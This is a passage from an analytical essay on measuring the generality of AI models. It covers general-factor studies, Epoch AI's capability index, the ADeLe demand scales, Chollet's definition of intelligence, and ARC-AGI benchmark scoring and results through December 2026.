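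The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on more data and was slightly larger on the five-benchmark set. Krakauer attributes it to real differences between the companies' designs. But the average score on those five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and models have less room to differ as scores approach the maximum. Jensen's statistical explanation of Spearman's law of diminishing returns may therefore apply here too.

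Krakauer also argues that models are specialising, apart from the general factor. When he subtracts the first component from the scores of the 19 models, the remainders on different benchmarks correlate at −0.24 on average, which he interprets as a trade-off between skill in one area and skill in another. But the subtraction would produce about this correlation whether or not there was any trade-off. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its general level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average correlation about −0.25.

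Two positive correlations in the remainders are more informative because they run against this effect. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and word problems correlated with programming (0.53). These may reflect real group factors, though 19 models is a small sample.

### Why the scores rise together

Most samples of language models mix old models with new ones and small models with large ones, which inflates the general factor. The same thing would happen if a psychologist gave the same tests to five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds and pooled the results, because the older children would do better at everything.

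To check the effect of model age, Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark's scores. The first component's share of the variance across the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairwise correlations stayed positive. So a model that scores above average for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on the others.

Kearns examined model size, measured by the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training. His data cover 4,395 models on 19 kinds of question, from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that the general ability found by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a proxy for size.

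His own results suggest a weaker conclusion. After he removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about the level found in people. In his preferred analysis, the dominant factor does split into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But that analysis both adds size and converts the scores to a different scale. Converting the scores alone gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so size can't be what broke up the factor. However, models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text, and a fuller measure of size might remove more of the correlation.

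The factor would be real even if it matched model size perfectly. If larger models are better at everything because they are larger, then size is a cause of general ability, just as growing up is in children. But buyers would then learn little from the factor that they couldn't get from the parameter count.

The correlations might also come from what models learn. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman that g could arise without a single underlying ability. If every test draws on many small skills, any two tests will share some of them, and their scores will correlate. Language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, and the same vocabulary and facts can help with a law question and a medical one. None of these studies measured what was in the training data, so nobody knows how much of the factor it explains.

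Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at. A company that trains its next model with all these benchmarks in mind can raise the scores together, just as a school might raise marks in every subject by drilling its pupils on past papers. The pupils' marks would then correlate strongly across subjects, but they might still struggle with an unfamiliar question.

For this reason, Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill a model has acquired for tasks like those in the test. They cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who made a similar objection in 2011 after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Engineers had built Watson for the show, so Detterman proposed giving it a new set of IQ tests written by experts on human intelligence. Factor analysis can't determine which of the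 two the factor represents, because intelligence and achievement can produce the same correlations.

The last explanation is that the benchmarks are too alike. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their 75% as evidence that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. In Ilić and Gignac's data, for example, the three tests of knowledge (law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts) correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were in effect one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions on which better models didn't do better. Test designers commonly do this to make a test more consistent, but it can also strengthen the correlations between tests.

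If this explanation is right, the factor should weaken when researchers add tests of a different kind. In the NeuroCognition data, scores on the picture matrices correlated at only 0.09 with models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. This is consistent with the explanation, but the correlation is based on at most ten models, so the true value could be anywhere from clearly negative to strongly positive. The average of all the NeuroCognition tests correlated with the standard benchmarks at 0.86.

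### Epoch AI's index

The most widely used single scale for models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, and an old model and a new one may have none in common, so a simple average would not work. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that solves this problem. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and predicts the model's score from the gap between them:

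score = σ(α(C − D))

- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, with 50% where C equals D.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve.

In Ho and colleagues' data, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. Software adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions are as close as possible to the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of these, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark connect the two, so even models with no test in common can be placed on one scale.

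The method assumes a single dimension. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. The method still works fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar one-dimensional model to a different mix of benchmarks and ranked 74 models in a similar order to Epoch's, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This agreement is weaker evidence if the models span several years, since ranking them by release date alone might also come fairly close to Epoch's order.

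The prediction errors show what one dimension misses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing real software. On a benchmark with images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses "Claudiness" to name the largest pattern left after removing the general dimension. A model with high Claudiness is strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics. Because the index is a single number, two models with the same index can suit very different jobs.

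It also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Ho and colleagues suspect that their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and they note that splitting one benchmark into two would in effect double its weight. The units have no natural meaning either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a gain of 15 points needn't represent the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), combining so many benchmarks means giving up meaningful units, because a scale tied to something concrete, such as the length of a task, can't include all of them.

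### What a strong or weak factor shows about breadth

The general factor explains more of the variance in test scores among models than among people, but this doesn't mean that models are broader than people. A group whose members differ greatly in overall ability will have a strong general factor, and models range from those small enough to run on a phone to the largest that companies can afford to train. Adults in an ordinary sample differ much less. A fair comparison would need people and models to take the same varied tests, in groups with a similar spread of ability.

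A weakening general factor wouldn't mean that models are becoming narrower, either. Suppose three early models score 20, 30 and 40 on programming, and each gets the same score for interpreting images. The correlation between the two tests is +1. Three later models score 90, 80 and 70 on programming and 70, 80 and 90 on images. The correlation is now −1, so there is no general factor, but every later model beats every early one on both tests. If a typical person scores 75 on each test, none of the early models reaches that level on either, while one later model reaches it on both and the other two each reach it on one.

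A strong factor is still useful for prediction. With one, we can reasonably guess a model's history score from its mathematics score, as long as the battery included both tests. The mathematics score is a much weaker guide to how well the model would remember a client's preferences from last month, because the battery included no test of that kind.

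## Can an ability profile predict success on new kinds of task?

Nobody can test a model on every task users will give it, so a claim that a model is broad always covers tasks outside the test. How reliable the claim is depends on how well results on the tested tasks predict results on the others. An average score predicts badly because it gives every question the same chance of success. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but a user can't tell from that figure whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be easy.

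*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares predicting success on a new task to predicting a high jump. Knowing only that an athlete has cleared 85% of her jumps doesn't let a coach predict the next one, but a coach who knows she can clear two metres can predict that she will fail at three. A similar prediction for a language model needs a scale that measures both the model's ability and the difficulty of the task.

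### Rating the demands of a task

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", provides 18 such scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced the method in a March 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

Each *demand scale* runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5+. In the preprint, eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, such as knowledge of the natural sciences or everyday life. The remaining two are volume, which is how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before in books or online. These two are included because a question can be hard or easy for reasons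 unrelated to the ability it is supposed to test. For example, ten simple sums marked all-or-nothing require no more skill at arithmetic than one, but there are ten chances to make a mistake. The method also records the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

A rubric describes every level of each scale and gives three sample questions for each level. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads the rubric and a new question, reasons step by step and assigns a level. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings.

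The researchers chose the abilities before looking at any scores. Factors derived from scores, by contrast, can change whenever new models are added to the sample. The *ADELE technical blog* presents choosing in advance as the more promising approach, though the profile will omit any ability nobody thought of.

### From a curve to an ability level

ADeLe plots a model's success against the demand level, with a separate characteristic curve for each scale. If a question requires a little chemistry and a lot of mathematics, a wrong answer is poor evidence about the model's chemistry, so the chemistry curve uses only questions on which no other demand is higher than the chemistry demand. The model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which the fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

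On natural science, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has an ability of 4.3. It correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions used to estimate that ability. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. Abilities above 5 are less certain because the battery has no questions at levels 6 and up. When fitting the curve of success rate against level, the researchers therefore assume that success falls to zero by level 20 and give that assumption half the weight.

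The preprint illustrates prediction with a system that has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task that requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same abilities. The preprint doesn't name the abilities, so the names below are hypothetical.

| Ability | System's level | Task's demand | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0 | Not needed |
| Social reasoning | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Everyday knowledge | 4 | 1 | +3 |
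| Chemistry | 2 | 0 | Not needed |

The system should fail because its social reasoning is two levels too low. Comparing averages would suggest success, since the system's abilities average 2.25 and the task's demands only 1.25. The profile also shows that better social reasoning or a simpler social situation could help the system succeed, while better chemistry would make no difference.

### How the levels relate to people

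The levels are meant to reflect how rare an ability is among people. For knowledge, they correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. The researchers estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, and extended this rule of thumb to all the scales. More formally, a question's level is the smallest l for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who gets it right. (The preprint has "highest" instead of "smallest", which must be a slip, because any larger group would also qualify.) This definition implies the following shares:

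| Level | Share of people who can answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least 95% |
| 1 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | Less than 0.03% |

The preprint suggests that the Sally-Anne test may be level 4 for social reasoning, which would put it beyond 99.7% of people, yet most children can pass it by about the age of five. In the test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The suggestion is only an illustration, but it shows that a rater can sensibly rank social puzzles on a scale without its levels matching any share of the population.

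Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to establish the match with data. They collected human results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. For each question, they told a language model who had taken the test and how many had succeeded, and asked it to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed. From these estimates they calculated how much rarer success becomes with each level, which need not be tenfold. On their version of the scale, one person in 10,000 can answer a level-4 question if success becomes ten times rarer with each level, but one in 81 can if it becomes three times rarer.

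With the scales adjusted this way, current models rank higher against people on knowledge than on the other abilities. Romero and colleagues checked their method by using a subgroup's results to estimate those of the full sample, and they report small errors for the best prompts. But everyone in those samples had taken the test, so the check can't show whether the language model's estimates are accurate for the many people in the world whom no such test has reached, such as a 70-year-old who left school at age ten.

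### What the ratings revealed about benchmarks and models

Many benchmarks measure something other than what their designers claimed. One set of civil service examination questions, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, also makes considerable demands on almost every other scale, so a model could fail it for many reasons besides poor logic. The demands of three tests of reasoning about time fall in such a narrow range that the tests can barely detect improvement outside it.

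Most of the 16,108 questions require no social or spatial reasoning. The researchers selected benchmarks with one checkable answer per question and excluded tasks that require long written answers. The 63 tasks are therefore less varied than a reader might expect from their number.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Larger models had higher knowledge abilities, although the gain from the second-largest to the largest model in a family was small. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, quantities, picking out relevant information and social reasoning. The social reasoning result is tentative because it depends on only about 300 questions.

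A total score can hide these differences. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters answered 75% of all the questions correctly, compared with 68% for a Llama model with 405 billion. Someone choosing between them by total score would pick the DeepSeek model, even for work that depends mostly on knowing facts, where small models tend to be weaker.

### Predicting success on unseen tasks

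The researchers trained a predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor uses a question's 18 demand levels and its guessing figure to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared this method with two others that use the question's text. One averages numerical representations of the words, and the other is a small language model they fine-tuned for this purpose.

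In the table, the percentage is the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model solves above one it fails. Guessing gives 50%, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question, because that ranks no question above another. The figure in brackets is the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and actual success rates.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
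|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 83.9% (1.1) | 81.0% (2.2) | 74.7% (3.7) |
| Average of word representations | 80.5% (3.2) | 74.0% (4.7) | 48.0% (11.4) |
| Further-trained language model | 84.0% (4.3) | 78.8% (7.5) | 69.2% (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the language model ranks questions as well as the demand levels do, but it takes 300 hours on a graphics processor instead of four seconds on a laptop. The demand levels do better when the researchers withhold whole tasks or benchmarks from the training data. A predictor that works from the text can learn that questions with certain wording are usually easy, which doesn't help when the wording changes. The demand levels remain useful because a logic question still requires logic in a new benchmark.

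A ranking accuracy of 74.7% is about halfway between guessing and perfection. The advantage was also uneven. For o1, the strongest model in the study, the demand levels ranked questions from new benchmarks correctly 71.0% of the time, barely more than the language model's 70.4%. Their predicted success rates were much more accurate, though, with an error of 1.5 points instead of 9.5. The researchers attribute the weak ranking result to a shortage of hard questions. That is plausible, since o1 got 84% of the battery right and left few failures to learn from, and a stronger model would leave even fewer.

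The predictor still reached 74.2% on new benchmarks with only six of the 19 numbers, so good prediction doesn't show that there are 18 separate abilities. The predictor learned from each model's record on thousands of rated questions, not from its ability profile, and could pick up combinations of demands that a profile leaves out. The preprint says that comparing a profile with a task's demands can also predict success, as in the social reasoning example, but it recommends the trained predictor.

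The withheld benchmarks were new to the predictor, but the language models' training data may have included those questions or similar ones. The experiment shows that demand levels help predict success on benchmarks the predictor has not seen. It is weaker evidence of how a model would do on tasks unlike anything in its training, the kind of task for which a claim of generality most needs support.

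### How far to trust a model as rater

Five of the preprint's authors rated 900 questions, with three of them rating each question, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. Before the meeting, their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random rating would produce. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86 and was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75. These figures are good, but outsiders with only the rubrics might agree less than people who helped write the paper.

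The study also used GPT-4o to help remove faulty questions and mark answers, and GPT-4o was one of the 15 models tested. Its success was the easiest to predict. This is unlikely to be because its ratings reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular, since the rival predictors did not use the ratings and also did best on GPT-4o.

For some abilities, a profile depends a good deal on which model does the rating. Prunty and colleagues wrote new rubrics for 18 abilities and had both GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them to nearly 20,000 questions. The two models' ratings were almost unrelated for attention and for remembering to do something later, so the team dropped those two abilities. For the other 16, the rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, and the ratings were usually within one level of each other. The team averaged the two models' ratings for these abilities.

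### Matching profiles to workplace tasks

In an August 2026 study, Prunty and colleagues wanted to help organisations decide which work to give to AI. Many of the 16 remaining abilities nearly always occurred in the same questions, so the team merged them into eight. They then estimated profiles for six Google and OpenAI systems.

In a survey of what jobs require, 410 employees in fields from warehousing to programming each chose the five most important activities in their job, such as checking or building rapport. For each activity, they designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by these points.

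Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. Most activities relied on the same core of knowledge, language, memory and planning, so the order of the systems barely changed between activities. The profiles added little to a single overall ranking for choosing among these six systems. Social activities were a partial exception, since GPT-4o mini rose to the top of the middle group for building rapport.

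All six systems appeared strongest on factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and weakest on planning, practical reasoning about actions and objects, and keeping track of things that are out of sight. Comparing abilities is less reliable than comparing systems. Prunty and colleagues say that level 4 on one ability may not equal level 4 on another, so a higher number for language than for planning may partly reflect how they wrote the two rubrics. The average estimate for factual knowledge, 5.6, is also higher than the level of any question in the battery. The tests were mostly text, and the systems took them without the notes, planning software and other tools a workplace might provide.

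The points measure how important an ability is to a job, not how much of it the job demands. A florist and an airline scheduler might both give planning 40 points, although the scheduler needs far more of it. A suitability score can therefore rank systems for a job, but it can't give the probability that any of them will succeed. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot. They did not test whether higher-scoring systems do the work better.

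### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Someone who tends to forget appointments can make up for it by planning the week carefully, but a good sense of space doesn't help someone drive who has never learned to use the pedals. When the preprint predicts failure from one weak ability, it assumes that tasks are like driving. Prunty and colleagues used a formula that covers both cases:

P = σ(a − (1/τ) × ln(mean of e^(−τm)))

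- P is the probability of success on a question.
- m is the margin, ability minus demand. The mean covers every ability that the question requires.
- τ sets how much weaknesses count. Near zero, the formula averages the margins, so strengths offset weaknesses. As τ grows, only the smallest margin matters.
- a is a constant that raises or lowers all the probabilities.
- σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's formula, with 50% at zero.

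The system in the earlier example had margins of −2 and +3. The table shows its chance of success when *a* is zero. It also shows the chance of success on a broader task that needs ten abilities, with a margin of −2 on one and +3 on the other nine.

| Rule | Two abilities needed | Ten abilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths offset weaknesses (τ near 0) | 62% | 92% |
| Compromise (τ = 1) | 21% | 56% |
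| Only the weakest ability counts (very large τ) | 12% | 12% |

Prunty and colleagues chose the compromise after simulating 20 artificial agents with known abilities and checking how well the method recovered those abilities. But they generated the agents' answers with the same formula they used to analyse them, so the simulation can't show which rule real tasks follow, a question they leave to future work. The answer matters most for broad jobs, where one serious weakness is easiest to miss among many strengths.

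## Can models learn an unfamiliar task as efficiently as people?

An ability profile describes what a model can do when the test begins, but not how well it can learn, which is the ability the hotel in the first section wanted in its new receptionist. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new tasks. He argues that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because its developers can also produce that skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or by giving it enormous amounts of training data.

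Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned, and can probably learn other things too. We can't infer the same about the chess computer Deep Blue, because its programmers supplied what it knew. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, got its skill from data, the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

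Chollet's simplest example is a table that stores a good response to every situation encountered so far. In a new situation, it copies the response from the most similar situation on record. With enough records, such a table could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling something really new than it was at the start.

### Local, broad and extreme generalisation

Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation by how much new situations differ from those a system has already encountered. *Local generalisation* covers new cases of a familiar task. For example, a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs can sort photographs it has never seen. *Broad generalisation* covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it. *Extreme generalisation* covers entirely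 new tasks, across an unknown range of domains, that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans and perhaps some other animals were capable of extreme generalisation, and that even the most advanced AI arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the range of human tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead use γ to measure evenness, which an agent can have without learning anything.

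A task can be new to a system but not to the people who built it. If a programmer reads an exam paper and writes a program that answers it, the questions are new to the program, but the programmer has already worked out how to answer them. Chollet therefore wants tests of *developer-aware generalisation*, in which neither the system nor its developers have seen the tasks before.

### Chollet's formula

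In words, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how far it has to generalise. Priors are whatever the system knows about a task before it starts to learn. The main version of the formula is:

I = average over all tasks T in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on solving it.
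- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through while learning, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to skill θ, so a system that learns the task half the time gets about half the credit.
- P is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- E is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, also as a share of the solution. A slow learner that needs the same lesson ten times has it counted ten times.
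- GD is the generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

(Chollet's text describes GD as the share that the training program "explains", but his equation gives the share left over. Only the equation fits his remark that a task has no generalisation difficulty if the training program already solves it.)

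Suppose that ω and θ are both 1 and that every system is sure to succeed. A quick learner starts with a tenth of the solution, receives another six tenths in training and has to work out the rest, so P is 0.1, E is 0.6 and GD is 0.3. Its score is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A slow learner that needs much of the material repeated might have an E of 1.4, which reduces the score to 0.2. If developers build nine tenths of the solution into a system, P is 0.9 and GD can't exceed the remaining 0.1, so the system can't score above 0.11 even if it needs no training.

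No computer can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, as K does in Legg and Hutter's formula. Chollet meant his formula to guide the design of tests. It measures information, so a system that learns from few examples scores well even if it uses a great deal of electricity.

The formula also leaves the tester to choose the tasks and their values, which Chollet accepts. He calls general intelligence a spectrum tied to a scope, rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale, and proposes human tasks as the scope because they are the only ones people can currently assess meaningfully. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence, which is enough to make it worth testing.

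### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as "keep only the largest shape", turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. To control for priors, the test requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after: that objects persist, that some of them pursue goals, and the basics of counting and geometry.

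The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and an annual competition. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% on both tests, as Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model initiative won the 2026 competition, where systems run without internet access, with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

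Some of this improvement may come from more training data rather than more efficient learning. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also describes how a developer could go further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times.

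Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that was trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, partly because the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder. The model has no other abilities, yet it matched the ARC-AGI-1 scores of vastly larger models, so a high score on that test doesn't require a general learner.

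### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell, and each game uses some of them. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help.

Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with its next action. It has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to get there. In tu93, for example, the player has to find a way through something like a maze while dealing with guards and moving patrols.

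Each game should have at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested for novelty. Two games were probably too similar if one program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

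Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder, and the designers gave them different mechanics so that practice on the public games would help less.

### How the scoring works

A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

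Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline, and a is the number the model takes. If the baseline is 10, a model that also takes 10 actions gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Because the ratio is squared, trial and error lowers the score sharply. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

ARC Prize's paper says that in its own runs, testers save money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The lowest possible score for completing a level is therefore 4%, and the model in the example that took 100 actions would get zero instead of 1%.

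Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. A model that completes the first four levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or 48%. If it took twice as many actions to complete those levels, it would score 12%. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median player on each level. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 60 actions. The old baseline would be 24 actions and the new one 30, so the score of a model that takes 30 actions rises from 64% to 100%. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that an efficient player could make up for one slow level. It explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*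 that the old baseline rewarded luck, because in at least one level a blind early choice could put the best possible result out of reach. ARC Prize put the combined effect of the changes at half a percentage point.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* still had both rules in November 2026. The foundation's paper instead caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level could score up to 132%. This difference affects only how much a fast level can offset a slow one, because no game can score above 100%.

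### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The baselines come from a study of 458 members of the public, who played in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. The later paper gives 486 participants, with 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. They could attempt each game only once, and staff asked them to stop after 20 minutes. ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of roughly ten people completed every level. On this basis, it describes the test as 100% solvable by humans.

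Most attempts failed, however. The results for the public games include these:

| Game | Attempts | Full solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. If every game counts equally, the average success rate is 45%. It may be lower for the private games, which are harder. "100% solvable" therefore means that each game could be solved by at least one person, not that a typical person can solve every game, or even most of them.

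The rule for accepting games also lets some very hard ones through by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a game, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten players will. But 42% probably understates what people could do if they tried harder. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many players must have given up long before the time limit, perhaps because an easier game might earn them $5 sooner.

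The published results for at least some games contradict Alberto's claim that humans reliably score above 90%. In sp80, two of the 12 players finished all six levels, and most of the others got no further than the second. Even if every player had been perfectly efficient on the levels they completed, their average score would be at most 35%.

ARC-AGI-2 has a similar problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the leaderboard lists a human panel at 100%, while the technical paper implies an average human score of about 53%.

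In an online comment, momom2 calls the contrast between "100%" for humans and "below 1%" for AI basically p-hacking, meaning that the testers chose a measure that would give the result they wanted. The criticism of the 100% is fair, because ARC Prize takes the human baseline from successful players and then counts it as 100%. Two people completed the last level of bp35, and the slower of them set the baseline. But the choice of measure can't explain the whole gap. Completing a game within the action limit earns at least 4%, so a model with an overall score of 0.5% can have completed no more than one game in eight.

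### Scores from March to December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of the four leading models that ARC Prize tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, scored 7.8%, and scores rose quickly after that.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's own features |
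|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from the competition results that ARC Prize released on the 4th, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

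The second column of scores exists because of a dispute over GPT-5.6. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the test with two settings of its own. One kept the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of cutting it off when the conversation grew too long. The score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, which put GPT-5.6 ahead of Claude Opus 5. People also disagreed over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

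According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

An earlier experiment supports this distinction. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness while working with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, a game the researchers had not seen, but stayed at 0% on bp35. The harness supplied a strategy that suited tr87 but did not help in bp35. A setting that only lets a model remember its own reasoning supplies no such strategy.

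### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both a *standard harness* and a *provider adapter*. In the standard harness, a model carries over only what it writes in its reply from one move to the next. The provider adapter keeps Astra's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to find out how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% result, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report.

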